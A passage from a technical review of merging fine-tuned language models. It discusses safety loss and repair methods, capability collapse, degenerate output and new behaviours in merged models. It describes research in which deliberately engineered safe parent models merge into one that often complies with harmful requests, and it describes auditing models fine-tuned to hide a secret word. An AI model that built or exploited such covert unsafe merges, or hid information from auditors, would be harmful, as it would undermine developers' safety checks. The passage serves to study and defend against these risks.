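The two tests also measure different things. The merged models scored well below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four equally common grades, probably because they often gave no grade at all. If so, they may still be able to recognize harm but no longer reliably answer with a grade. Similarly, the recognition copy's refusal rate of 0.8% may only mean that it replied to harmful requests with a grade. Merging might have weakened its tendency to give grades, allowing the tendency to refuse that it inherited from the base model to return.

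Still, the experiment qualifies the rule about shared and unshared traits. A trait that only one copy has can dominate a merge if its training changed the weights much more, whether or not the trait is desirable. In this case the larger change was refusal. If one copy had spent months learning to please its users and another had received brief safety training, the larger change could well be flattery. Roy and colleagues cite earlier research in which safety training made only small changes to a model's weights, so other traits may often dominate refusal in a merge.

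### SafeMERGE

Djuhera and colleagues designed SafeMERGE to repair a model that has lost some of its safety during fine-tuning. The method compares the fine-tuned model with a safety-aligned one layer by layer, and merges the two only in layers where fine-tuning seems to have moved away from safe behavior. It leaves the other fine-tuned layers unchanged.

The comparison uses cosine similarity. As Roy and colleagues describe the method, it computes

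$$c^{(\ell)}=\frac{\tau_{\text{task}}^{(\ell)}\cdot\tau_{\text{safe}}^{(\ell)}}{\|\tau_{\text{task}}^{(\ell)}\|\,\|\tau_{\text{safe}}^{(\ell)}\|}$$

for each layer $\ell$, where $\tau_{\text{task}}$ is the change made by fine-tuning and $\tau_{\text{safe}}$ the change made by safety training. Suppose that safety training changed two weights in a layer by (0.6, 0.8). If fine-tuning changed them by (1, 0), the similarity is 0.6, and with a threshold of 0.5 the layer stays as it is. If fine-tuning changed them by (1, −1), the similarity is −0.14, and the method intervenes. Djuhera and colleagues then merge the layer with the safe model's, whereas Roy and colleagues describe replacing the fine-tuned change with the safe one entirely.

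Djuhera and colleagues tested SafeMERGE on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, which they had fine-tuned on math word problems and biomedical questions. They report that SafeMERGE consistently led to fewer harmful outputs than other defenses did, without significantly reducing performance on the tasks and sometimes improving it.

However, cosine similarity is a crude measure of safety. It ignores the size of a change, which the Gemma experiment suggests is important. It may also flag harmless changes, because unrelated tasks tend to have nearly orthogonal task vectors. Even the two safety-related task vectors in the Gemma experiment had a similarity close to zero, so a threshold well above zero in Roy and colleagues' formula would probably have flagged most layers.

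### AlignMerge

Roy and colleagues' own method, AlignMerge, treats merging as an optimization problem. It looks for a change $\Delta$ to a trusted instruction-tuned model $\theta_0$ that minimizes

$$\sum_k\lambda_k\|\Delta-\tau_k\|_G^2\;+\;a\,\|P\Delta\|_F^2\;+\;b\,\big[\max\{0,\;A_{\min}-A(\theta_0+\Delta)\}\big]^2.$$

Each part has a separate purpose:

1. **Stay close to the parents.** The first sum is the squared distance to the parents' task vectors, with more weight on directions that strongly affect the model's outputs. Without the other two parts, the solution would be a weighted average of the parents.
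2. **Protect safety-relevant directions.** To find these, Roy and colleagues compute gradients on safety prompts and keep the few directions that affect the answers most. $P$ picks out the part of $\Delta$ that lies in these directions, and $F$ makes changes more costly where the answers are more sensitive.
3. **Keep a minimum safety score.** $A$ measures how clearly the model's internal representations separate safe from unsafe behavior. The penalty applies only if the score falls below $A_{\min}$, which is a chosen fraction of the trusted model's score.

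For example, suppose a model has two weights, only weight 1 is relevant to safety, with a sensitivity of 4, and the parents' average change is (1, 1). If $a = 1$, $G$ treats both weights equally, and the safety score stays above its minimum, then AlignMerge minimizes $(\Delta_1-1)^2+4\Delta_1^2$ for weight 1. This gives $\Delta_1=0.2$, which is 80% smaller than the parents' average change. Weight 2 keeps its full change of 1.

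Roy and colleagues compared AlignMerge with other methods on five families of models. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Model | Toxic outputs | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted instruction-tuned model | 18.4% | 78.2 |
| Separate safety-trained model | 6.1% | 74.6 |
| Two specialists | 25.8% and 24.1% | 82.4 and 83.1 |
| Plain average | 22.7% | 82.0 |
| TIES | 17.6% | 81.5 |
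| SafeMERGE | 11.8% | 80.9 |
| Hammoud and colleagues' method with safety questions | 10.5% | 81.2 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3% | 82.0 |

In the other four families, the average rate of toxic outputs was 8.9% with AlignMerge, 12.4% with SafeMERGE and 23.4% with plain averaging. Both safeguards seem to contribute. In the Llama model, the rate rose to 14.7% when Roy and colleagues stopped protecting safety-relevant directions, and to 13.9% when they removed the minimum score.

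These are good results, but Roy and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and toxicity isn't the same as willingness to help with a harmful request. The penalty also discourages all movement in the safety-relevant directions, whether harmful or helpful. The merged Llama model ended up 0.16 away from the trusted model in these directions, almost as far as the separate safety-trained model (0.18). Both were less toxic than the trusted model, so some of the movement must have been an improvement.

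### Choosing the reference model

All of these repairs depend on a model the developer already trusts. SafeMERGE needs a safety-aligned model to compare layers with. AlignMerge needs a trusted starting point, and its tests also included a separate safety-trained model among the parents. Hammoud and colleagues' method needs at least one parent that refuses, because it discards any harmful question that every parent answers. If the trusted model has a flaw, such as a kind of harmful request it fails to recognize, the repairs may preserve or even spread it.

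For copies of an assistant, the natural reference is again the model they all started from, as long as its safety training was good. Using the latest merged model as the reference for the next merge would be riskier. Suppose AlignMerge allows each merge to lose up to 5% of the reference model's safety score. If the reference stays fixed, the score should remain at about 95% of the original or higher. If the developer updates the reference after every merge, ten merges within the limit could reduce the score to about 60% of the original, since $0.95^{10}\approx0.60$.

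## Experiments in which merged models lose capabilities

A merged model can still refuse harmful requests but become bad at the tasks the original models performed. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) defines merging collapse as the loss of abilities when copies that work well separately are merged.

They used eight base models from the Llama, Qwen and T5 families, the largest with 14 billion weights. For each base model, they trained one copy on each of eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of short tests of language understanding. They then merged the eight copies with plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and SLERP. These are some of the accuracies for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B:

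| Task | Specialist | Plain average | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a review positive?) | 97.1% | 95.1% | 96.1% | 92.4% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 91.9% | 90.1% | 88.2% | 57.8% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 90.4% | 78.2% | 81.6% | 85.5% |
| QQP (do two questions ask the same thing?) | 88.7% | 62.4% | 70.8% | 76.0% |
| WNLI (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 84.5% | 12.7% | 12.7% | 19.7% |

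Plain averaging kept 98% of the specialist's accuracy on MNLI but only 15% on WNLI. The WNLI figures need some caution because every score is a multiple of 1/71, which implies a test set of about 71 questions. Plain averaging scored 12.7% and task arithmetic 11.3%, a difference of one question. The collapse is still too large to be chance, since guessing between two answers would get about 35 questions right and the merged model got 9. Including WNLI also raises the 14-billion-weight model's mean loss under plain averaging from under 10% to 19%.

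The QQP loss may be larger than recorded. In seven of the 15 Qwen merges, including all five with 7 billion weights, the QQP score was exactly 63.2%. Different merging rules are unlikely to produce the same score by chance, so these models probably gave the same answer to every question. If so, they had lost the skill completely, and the recorded loss is only 25% to 28% because Cao and colleagues divide the merged model's score by the specialist's without first subtracting what a model can score with no skill.

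The paper concludes that collapse depends on the tasks and hardly on the merging rule. That is a fair summary for four of the rules, but DARE was often much worse. In Llama-3.1-8B, merging with DARE lost 66% on average, compared with 22% for plain averaging.

A second experiment used LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B that other researchers had trained on a wide range of tasks. It merged 25 random groups of eight adapters and scored each merged model by how closely its answers matched reference answers. In about two thirds of the groups, the score on at least one task fell by more than 30%. Only one group kept every task within 10% of its original score.

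These figures describe the worst task in each group, so they don't mean that most skills collapse. If every task independently had a 13% chance of losing more than 30%, about two thirds of the groups would contain at least one such task. Still, a developer who merges eight specialists will probably get a model that can no longer do one of their tasks adequately.

### Mismatched representations as a warning sign

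To find out what predicts collapse, Cao and colleagues ran all eight Qwen2.5-3B copies on the same 40 prompts, five from each task, and compared their hidden states, the numbers a network computes internally while producing an answer. They measured the distance between the last-layer hidden states of each pair of copies, then rescaled the distances into similarity scores from 0 for the most distant pair to 1 for the closest.

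They also computed four measures of conflict between the copies' weight changes: the difference between the changes relative to their total size, the share of weights where the signs of the changes didn't match, the size of the difference at those weights, and the cosine similarity. Then they merged all 28 pairs of copies.

The similarity of the hidden states correlated significantly with merging loss under every rule except DARE, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.006. None of the four weight measures correlated significantly with it under any rule. With 28 pairs, a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59, and the lowest p-value for a weight measure, 0.085, corresponds to about 0.33. Hidden states were therefore the better predictor, but the experiment doesn't show that conflicts between weights are irrelevant.

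For larger merges, each task's difficulty score is 1 divided by its copy's average similarity to the other copies. In the GLUE merge, WNLI scored 4.89, QQP 2.51 and the other six tasks between 1.47 and 1.78, which matches the results well. But the score did not predict some collapses among the Mistral adapters. In one group, two tasks with scores of 1.62 and 1.94 lost between 30% and 58%, while a task with a score of 2.78 lost at most 16%.

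The researchers also used the difficulty score to repair a group of tasks. One task had lost 71% under TIES, and when they replaced it with tasks that had lower scores, the worst loss in the group fell to 18% or 19%. This is weaker evidence for the score than it seems, because the other tasks in the original group had lost about 16% at worst. Removing the collapsed task would have helped no matter how it was identified, and a randomly chosen replacement might have done just as well.

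The last layer's hidden state largely determines the next word a model writes, so the distance between two copies' hidden states there may partly measure how differently they would answer the same prompt. That distance could be large for copies with different jobs even if they interpreted the prompt in the same way.

### What the theoretical bound limits

Cao and colleagues explain collapse with a theorem about hidden states. Let $\Delta$ be the largest distance between any two parents' hidden states, averaged over inputs, and $d$ the number of dimensions of the hidden state. Their introduction claims that no weighted average of the parents can bring the largest squared distance to a parent below

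$$\frac{d}{2(d+1)}\,\Delta^2.$$

Two models are enough to refute this. If their hidden states are $\Delta$ apart, the midpoint is $\Delta/2$ from each, so the squared distance is $\Delta^2/4$. The formula gives this value only when $d = 1$. It gives $\Delta^2/3$ when $d = 2$ and almost $\Delta^2/2$ for the thousands of dimensions in a language model.

The theorem differs from the introduction's claim. It states that every merge has a squared distance of at least $\Delta^2/4$ to some parent, and that at least one weighted average is within a squared distance of $\frac{d}{2(d+1)}\Delta^2$ of every parent. The larger number is therefore an upper limit for the best merge, not a minimum for all merges.

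Three models at the corners of an equilateral triangle reach this upper limit in two dimensions, because the center is at a squared distance of $\Delta^2/3$ from each corner. (The theorem also gives $\Delta^2/4$ as the minimum that a merge can attain, which the triangle contradicts.) For $N$ parents equally far apart, the smallest attainable value is $\frac{N-1}{2N}\Delta^2$, however many dimensions the hidden state has. That is $0.25\Delta^2$ for two parents, $0.33\Delta^2$ for three and $0.44\Delta^2$ for eight, so the value gets worse with more parents but levels off quickly.

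Neither number limits what a merged model can do. The floor of $\Delta^2/4$ applies to any single model, including one trained on all the tasks together. Such a model might do every task well with hidden states unlike any specialist's. The upper limit holds only if averaging the weights also averages the hidden states. Cao and colleagues derive this from linear mode connectivity, but that property concerns only the loss. If every weighted average had a low loss, as the theorem assumes, there would be no collapse to explain. The theorem is a reasonable motivation for measuring hidden states, but the evidence that they matter comes from the experiments.

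### Predicting collapse from the weights

Song and Zheng take the findings on hidden states to mean that developers should check representations first and conflicts between weights second. A newer study had more success with weights. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, measure how much the copies' changes to each weight vary, and average this variance over the weights. If $I$ is the average variance, $K$ the number of copies and $c$ a factor that scales the averaged change, their score is

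$$c\,\sqrt{I/K}.$$

If two copies change a weight by 3 and −1, the variance of their changes is 4. If they change it by 30 and 10, the variance is 100, although the signs now agree. The four weight measures that Cao and colleagues used don't reflect this difference in size, because they stay the same when all the copies' changes are multiplied by ten. This may be why the measures predicted so little. Lee and colleagues also found that conflicting signs were a poor warning of harm, since more sign conflict tended to go with harmless merges in their experiments.

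A test of the score covered 22 merges from four model families. Seven merges fell far below the base model, and a single threshold flagged five of these and none of the 15 harmless ones. Predictions for 14 more merges, made with the threshold fixed and before the merges were run, were right 12 times. Predicting in advance is good practice, although calling every merge harmless would have been right 15 times out of 22 in the first set.

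In their main example, Lee and colleagues merged the mathematics and coding versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The mathematics specialist solved 84% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and the coding specialist solved 82%. The merged model solved 22%, even though they had applied only half of the averaged change. On HumanEval, the two specialists scored 34% and 60%, and the merged model scored 13%.

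Both parents were good at school mathematics, but the merged model wasn't. This is an important exception to the rule that averaging keeps what the copies share. The changes the parents didn't share were apparently large enough to damage a skill that both had.

Lee and colleagues repair such merges with PRISM, which averages the copies' changes, shrinks each average by a threshold, and sets any smaller than the threshold to zero. Each layer's threshold depends on how much the copies disagree in that layer. In a layer with 100 million weights, it is about six times the typical disagreement, so very few changes remain. PRISM brought the GSM8K score back to 81%, but on MATH, a set of harder problems, the merged model scored 30%, compared with 54% for the mathematics specialist.

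Lee and colleagues report that the repaired merges perform about as well as the base model on their general tests. This is a modest result for re-synchronization, because a developer could match the base model by reloading it. The repair prevents damage but also discards much of what the specialist models had learned.

The same study gives the most direct evidence on how specialization affects merging. Lee and colleagues trained one copy of a base model on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts, and tracked the pair's score during training. At a fixed learning rate, the score grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, so four times as much training would double it. When they continued training at a higher learning rate, each copy improved in its own domain, but the score passed the threshold and plain averaging became destructive, as they had predicted.

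So copies with different jobs can become harder to merge as they get better at those jobs. A developer could track the score during training and merge before it reaches the threshold. However, the score is zero when all copies change in exactly the same way, even if the change is harmful, so it cannot detect shared drift.

### Merging fine-tunes found in the wild

Hitit and colleagues studied copies with overlapping or conflicting purposes, unlike the specialists in the earlier experiments, which had clearly different tasks. They took four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and collected 12 public fine-tunes of each. They merged random subsets of these fine-tunes with six methods and tested the merged models on 16 general benchmarks.

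Only task arithmetic reliably improved on the base model. The experiments divided the summed task vectors by the number of models, so in practice task arithmetic was plain averaging. The table gives the share of merges that beat the base model and the average change in percentage points. Iso-C is a newer method that gives every direction in the merged change the same strength.

| Models merged | Plain averaging | TIES | Iso-C |
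|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merge) | 25%, −1.11 | 25%, −1.11 | 25%, −1.11 |
| 2 | 49%, −0.02 | 78%, +0.11 | 33%, −0.47 |
| 4 | 88%, +0.50 | 85%, +0.14 | 30%, −1.23 |
| 6 | 100%, +0.74 | 87%, +0.18 | 12%, −1.97 |
| 12 | 100%, +1.02 | 75%, +0.13 | 0%, −5.36 |

For three of the four base models, plain averages of four or more models also beat the best single fine-tune. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best fine-tune beat plain averages of every size.

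Hitit and colleagues attribute the pattern to cancellation. The task vectors were nearly orthogonal, and twelve orthogonal vectors of equal length average to a vector only 29% as long. The merged model therefore stays close to the base model, which limits the damage merging can do. When they summed the task vectors instead of averaging them, accuracy became much more sensitive to the scaling factor and fell quickly as the factor rose. TIES prevents cancellation, so it damaged the model at normal scale. Hitit and colleagues therefore set its scaling factor to 0.1, which probably also limited its gains.

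The one-point gain over the base model is real but small, and it doesn't measure retention. Most of the individual fine-tunes were worse than the base model on these benchmarks, so averaging partly undid their damage. The benchmarks also didn't test most of the skills the fine-tunes were made for. One fine-tune evaluates offers from the television show *Shark Tank*, and nobody checked whether the merged models could still do that.

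Hitit and colleagues also ran a smaller test with distinct roles. They merged three mathematics models with three medical models, and compared the result with merges of only the mathematics models or only the medical ones. For Qwen3-8B, the merge of all six performed almost identically to the single-subject merges in both subjects, which suggests that different roles don't always conflict. But the test compared merges only with each other, so it doesn't show how much of an individual specialist's skill any of them kept.

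### Text that degenerates

Most benchmarks require only short answers, so a model can pass them even if its longer answers deteriorate. In *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) studied merging as a way to adjust models to different human preferences. A developer can mix two models, or go beyond either one by exaggerating the difference between them. They tested task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE with TIES on sixteen models of 7 to 70 billion weights, and found that merging could make parts of the text degenerate even when overall performance seemed to improve.

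*LED-Merging* (2025) describes a merge of assistant, mathematics and coding versions of Llama 3 8B that kept repeating a phrase about "2 weeks" whatever the input was. Other merged models in the paper found the right answer and then repeated it many times. A program that only looks for the right answer would count this output as a success, though a user would not.

A possible cause is that language models write one token at a time and read their own earlier output. *DARTS* (2026) argues that merging errors at each position affect that token and every later one. If a merged model had a 0.1% chance of slipping into repetition at each token, it would do so in 63% of 1,000-token answers.

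Problems like this may also explain some of the collapses on GLUE. With DARE, the 7-billion-weight Qwen model scored 0.0% on SST-2, which has only two possible answers. A model that had forgotten how to judge reviews would still get about half of them right by guessing, so this one probably stopped giving answers that the scoring program could recognize. The answers are useless either way, but a little further training might restore a lost format more easily than a lost skill.

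### Larger models and more parents

The most extensive evidence in favor of merging comes from Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They trained specialists in nine areas of mathematics, science and code from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and evaluated 10,866 merged models. The average loss fit a simple formula closely. With $N$ weights in the model and $k$ parents, it is

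$$L(N,k)=L_*+\frac{B}{N^{\beta}}+\frac{A_0}{N^{\gamma}(k+b)},$$

where the other letters are constants fitted to the measurements. Loss falls as models get larger and as more parents join, but the benefit of each additional parent shrinks quickly. Five parents gave about 85% of the improvement available from nine, and six gave 90%. The merging rule mattered less and less, and with eight parents in the 32-billion-weight model, the rules differed by about 2% or less.

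Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to merge. With nine parents, the loss fell from 0.739 in the smallest model to 0.430 in the one with 32 billion weights. But larger models have a lower loss even without merging, so these results don't show that they keep a larger share of what each specialist learned.

The GLUE results do measure that share, and they are mixed. Under plain averaging, the mean loss fell from 29% in the smallest T5 model to 20% in the largest. In Qwen2.5, it rose from 14% at 3 billion weights to 19% at 14 billion. Most of that rise comes from WNLI's 71 questions, and without them the loss stays at 9% to 10%. Larger models may lose less when merged, but a developer shouldn't rely on size to protect specialists.

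The formula describes the benefit of more parents only as an average over different sets of parents. For algebra, eight of the nine single models are specialists in something else, so the average algebra loss can fall as the sets grow even if the merge is no better at algebra than the algebra specialist.

The theory behind the formula explains what happens to the specialists' individual changes. Suppose each task vector is a shared part $\mu$ plus an individual part that varies at random with covariance $\Sigma$. If the merge is a plain average and $H$ is the curvature of the loss, then the expected loss is approximately

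$$L(\theta_0+\mu)+\frac{1}{2k}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma).$$

As $k$ grows, the second term vanishes because the individual parts cancel, so the merged model approaches the base model plus the average change. Merging more parents is therefore safer and more predictable, partly because it removes what is peculiar to each parent. This helps if the peculiarities are noise, but they may include a specialist's skill.

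How similar the copies are may matter as much as how many there are. Wang and colleagues trained all nine specialists with the same settings, on solutions written by one model, DeepSeek-R1. The specialists therefore probably shared a reasoning style and an answer format, whereas copies trained on separate GLUE tasks did not. A developer who controls the training could keep copies similar by giving them all the same learning rate and answer format, plus some common data.

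If some copies still drift too far apart, the developer could merge only those with similar jobs, choosing the groups by the variance of the copies' changes and the distance between their hidden states. That would preserve more of each specialist's skill, but the copies would be identical only within each group.

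## Experiments in which merged models do something no parent did

A merged model can behave unlike any of its parents. Lee and colleagues merged a mathematics model with a coding model, and the result did far worse than either parent at school math problems. For re-synchronization, the most worrying possibility is that merging well-behaved copies produces a harmful behavior none of them had, which every copy then receives.

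### A test for new behavior

To test for this, a developer gives the parents and the merged model the same prompts and scores one behavior, such as how often each model refuses. If the parents score $s_1,\dots,s_K$, the merged model has done something new when

$$s_{\text{merged}}>\max_k s_k\quad\text{or}\quad s_{\text{merged}}<\min_k s_k$$

by more than sampling error. Ueda, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*, use the first half of this test. Their "Outperform Gap" is the merged model's score minus its best parent's.

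Sampling error can be large enough to explain why a merged model scores higher than both parents. Suppose the parents refuse 40% and 50% of 100 harmful requests, and the merged model refuses 56%. The standard error of the difference between 50% and 56% is about 7 points, so the 6-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference. With 1,000 requests, the standard error is about 2 points, and the same gap would be fairly good evidence.

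Trying many merges and reporting the best one causes a similar problem. Hitit and colleagues' largest gain on any single benchmark was 13.07%, on a test of physical reasoning, and it came from merging twelve fine-tunes with Iso-C. That merge also lowered average accuracy more than any other combination in their study. They had hundreds of combinations of base model, merging rule and benchmark, so one extreme result is weak evidence of what merging usually does.

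The comparison should also include the base model. If fine-tuning lowered two copies' scores on a general-knowledge test from 70% to 60% and their merge scores 66%, the merge beats both parents only because it has moved back toward the base model. Ueda and colleagues saw this kind of recovery when they merged specialists with their base model.

New behavior comes in three kinds:

- **Damage** means that the merged model is worse than every parent at something. Text that degenerates into repetition belongs here, even though no parent wrote it.
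- **Improvement** means that it is better than every parent.
- **A new coherent behavior** is something that the parents almost never do and the merged model does regularly and competently, such as giving harmful advice.

Many of the losses in merged models don't pass this test. A merge of eight specialists that forgets one specialist's task may still be no worse at that task than the other seven specialists. The lopsided merges of a harm-grading copy and a refusing copy don't pass either. Choudhary and colleagues reported three scores for each of four merges. Ten of the twelve scores lie within the parents' range, and the other two fall outside it by less than a point.

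### Improvement beyond both parents

Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, merged the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B with the mathematics version, and separately with the coding version. They used five merging rules and tested the merged models on reasoning, science and mathematics. The merged models mostly scored between their parents. SLERP beat both parents on more subtasks than any other rule, while TIES, with or without DARE, often did worse than both parents.

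A merged model can beat both of its parents on some subtasks by chance. If all three models were equally good, the merged model would score highest on about a third of the subtasks and lowest on another third. A few wins over both parents are therefore not evidence of a real improvement.

Sigrist and Waldis also trained simple classifiers to read linguistic properties from each model's last-layer hidden states, using more than 160 tests. When the parents were the instruction-tuned and mathematics models, nearly every merging rule produced a model whose hidden states encoded word and sentence structure more strongly than either parent's did. The differences were smaller for meaning, reasoning and the structure of longer texts.

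This is a change in the merged models' representations, but it may not affect what they do. A classifier can read information from a hidden state even if the model never uses that information. Across models, the scores for word and sentence structure had correlations of only 0.14 to 0.33 with benchmark scores, and the highest of these accounts for about 11% of the variation.

#### Combining skills that the parents already had

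Ueda and colleagues found a clearer gain in behavior. They took three public versions of Llama-3-8B that other groups had trained further, one each on finance, mathematics and Japanese text, and tested merges on 18 financial tasks. After merging each specialist with the base model, they combined the finance and mathematics models. With task arithmetic or TIES, the merged model's average score was more than 2 points higher than the better parent's.

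Adding the Japanese model lowered the overall score. Most of the three-way merges scored lower in total than using the best parent for each task would have. Parents with similar weights tended to gain more from merging, but similarity didn't predict whether a merge would beat its best parent.

For each merging rule, Ueda and colleagues tried nine settings and kept the one with the highest score. If they chose it using the same tasks they reported results on, some of the 2-point gain is luck. But a real gain would be unsurprising, because many financial questions require both arithmetic and knowledge of finance. A model that is fairly good at both could beat a parent that is strong in only one.

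The Japanese company Sakana AI used this effect deliberately. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) describes merging one Japanese language model with two mathematics models to get a model that could solve math problems in Japanese. An evolutionary algorithm tried 1,000 merging recipes and kept the one that solved the most problems in a search set of 1,069. The final test used 250 different problems, so a recipe that had only been lucky in the search would have lost its advantage. The merged model outscored all three parents.

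An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. This rule makes it easy for a merged model to outscore both parents. Suppose a Japanese model always writes in Japanese but gets 10% of the problems right, while a mathematics model gets 70% right but writes in Japanese only 20% of the time. If the two requirements are independent, the models score 10% and 14%. A merged model that gets 50% right and writes in Japanese 90% of the time scores 45%, although it solves fewer problems than the mathematics model and writes in Japanese less often than the Japanese model.

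The merged model is more useful than its parents, and its behavior is new by the test above, but each of the two skills behind that behavior came from a parent. Finding the model also took a search through 1,000 merging recipes, so it is weak evidence about what a single plain average would do.

#### Exaggerating a change that the parents share

The largest improvements come from a study of chain-of-thought reasoning, the text a model writes before giving its answer. This reasoning is called faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of three language models to write more faithful reasoning and then merged the copies in pairs.

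Each copy trained on one of four tests. The first cuts the reasoning short, the second replaces it with dots, the third inserts a mistake and the fourth rewords part of it. The score is how far the probability of the original answer then falls. If the answer depends on the reasoning, it should fall in the first three tests, so higher scores are better. Rewording keeps the meaning, so the best score in the fourth test is 0. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions:

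| Model | Cut short | Replaced with dots | Mistake inserted | Reworded (best is 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.121 | 0.155 | 0.097 | −0.022 |
| Copy trained on cut-short reasoning | 0.148 | 0.154 | 0.122 | −0.004 |
| Copy trained on dots | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.138 | −0.011 |
| Merge of the two copies | 0.376 | 0.380 | 0.226 | −0.040 |

The merged model scored more than twice as high as either parent on the first two tests. Four copies of each of three base models make 18 pairs, with 54 scores on the tests where higher is better. Of these, 44 were above both parents' scores, six were between them and four were below both. Some of the 44 gains were tiny, and 25 remain if differences under 0.04 count as noise. That threshold is roughly the margin of error that Sun, Wang and colleagues report for one comparison in Llama. Of the 25 remaining gains, 17 are in Llama.

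All 18 merged models did worse on the rewording test, scoring further from 0 than the original model they came from, even when one of the parents had trained on that test. The merged models' answers may simply have become more sensitive to any change in the reasoning, which improves the first three scores and worsens this one.

Another possible explanation is that task arithmetic exaggerated a change that both parents shared, since it can overshoot on such changes. If so, even a merge of two identical copies might score far above either copy, although they would have no differences to combine. The pair in the table had moderately similar task vectors, and this pairing generally produced the largest gains.

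To rule this out, one would enlarge a single parent's task vector to the same length and see whether its score rises as much, but the published comparison includes the parents only at their original strength. Plain averaging doesn't enlarge shared changes, so a developer who re-synchronizes copies that way should not expect gains like these.

### Safe parents with an unsafe merge

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes models that each refused harmful requests but often complied once merged, giving harmful responses up to 85.4% of the time. The researchers engineered these parents to produce an unsafe merge. The result shows that safe parents can produce an unsafe merge, but not how often this happens by accident.

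Song and Zheng warn that merged models may show unsafe behaviors that their parents did not. They present this as a possibility and don't estimate how often it would happen.

The best evidence on accidental cases is the control test by Zhe and colleagues, in which merges of safe fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to 0.0% of plainly worded harmful requests. That figure is an average over ten pairs and must be below 0.05% to round to 0.0%, so no single pair can have exceeded 0.5%. Zhe and colleagues attribute the weaknesses the merged models did have to their shared pretrained model, not to merging.

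If each of the six chat models in that test contributed ten merges, there were 60 merges and no clear failure. By a standard rule of thumb, no failures in 60 independent trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%. The evidence here is somewhat weaker because the merges shared parents and so were not fully independent. Even a 1% failure rate would matter to a developer who plans to merge hundreds of times.

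The worst of Hammoud and colleagues' three-model merges was nearly 17 points less safe than its least safe parent, a gap about ten times its standard error. By the test above, this merge was new in a harmful way. Nobody had designed the parents to cause this, though not all of them were safe.

However, this looks more like damage than a new disposition. The merge apparently erased much of one parent's refusal training, and all three parents already gave some unsafe answers. A merged model that answers harmful requests its parents would have refused is dangerous, but that is different from pursuing a new harmful aim.

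A merge could also become more harmful by combining its parents' abilities, as Sakana AI's merge did to become better at Japanese mathematics. One parent might know a dangerous subject but refuse to discuss it, while another might know little but answer any question. Both would pass a test that looks for answers that are both harmful and accurate, but their merge might have enough knowledge and willingness to fail it. Zhe and colleagues' test couldn't have revealed this problem because all the parents in it refused to answer.

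### A skill that appeared only with joint training

Zhou and Rodolà made the most direct attempt to create a new ability by merging, in the same paper as their experiments on misalignment. They used activation oracles, which are language models trained to take another model's internal activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. An auditor could use one to uncover information hidden in a model.

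The experiment used two publicly released oracles as parents. One had learned to answer classification questions about activations, and the other to answer questions about a model's system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation. A third oracle had trained on both tasks together. All three were LoRA adapters for the base model Qwen3-8B.

None of them had trained on the test task. Other researchers had fine-tuned target models to conceal a secret word, and the oracle had to name the word from the target's activations. Zhou and Rodolà left out prompts where the base model alone revealed the word. They merged the two parents with many mixing weights and also tried TIES.

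| Oracle | Secret words named |
|---|---|
| Each parent | at most 9.5% |
| Merges of the two parents | 6.2% to 12.6% |
| Joint training on both tasks | 23.7% |

The jointly trained oracle's score for naming secret words was higher than the sum of the two parents' scores. The best merge, an equal mix, reached only 53% of the joint oracle's accuracy on this task, which needed both kinds of training. After correcting for guessing, Zhou and Rodolà found that the same merge kept 84% of the joint oracle's skill at classification, which one parent already had.

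#### Why no mixing weight could reach the joint oracle

Geometry is part of the explanation. The parents' weight changes are like two arrows lying on a floor, one pointing east and the other north. Every weighted combination of them also lies on the floor, so none can match the change produced by joint training if that change points mostly upward.

To measure how far the joint oracle's arrow rises, Zhou and Rodolà looked for the closest point on the floor:

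$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\left\|\Delta W_{\text{joint}}-\alpha\,\Delta W_{1}-\beta\,\Delta W_{2}\right\|_F^2.$$

Here the $\Delta W$ are the oracles' changes to the base model, the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the parents, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The mixing factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can be any numbers, so this allows more combinations than averaging, which requires them to add up to 1.

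The closest point captured only 37% of the joint change's squared length, so the arrow in the picture rises from the floor at about 53 degrees. For a second family of oracles, built on Gemma-2-9B-IT, the closest point captured 30%. Choosing separate mixing factors for each part of the network raised these figures only to 40% and 33%.

The parents' changes were nearly orthogonal, with cosine similarities of 0.08 and 0.04, so they weren't canceling each other out. A better method of resolving conflicts between them would therefore not have helped much. TIES treats every weight separately, so it isn't limited to linear combinations of the parents' changes. It could have done better in principle, but it didn't in the test.

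One number in the paper doesn't fit this account. A table reports a cosine similarity of −0.43 between the classification parent and the part that no linear combination of the parents can reach. That similarity should be zero, because the remainder from a least-squares fit is always orthogonal to both parents. The table may define the remainder differently.

A large distance between weights also doesn't have to mean a large difference in behavior. Two joint oracles trained from different random starts might differ just as much and still be equally good at naming secret words. Zhou and Rodolà therefore tested what the missing part does. Added to the base model by itself, it named no secret words at all. They then started from the closest point on the floor and gradually added the missing part:

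$$\Delta W(\gamma)=\Delta W_{\text{floor}}+\gamma\,(\Delta W_{\text{joint}}-\Delta W_{\text{floor}}).$$

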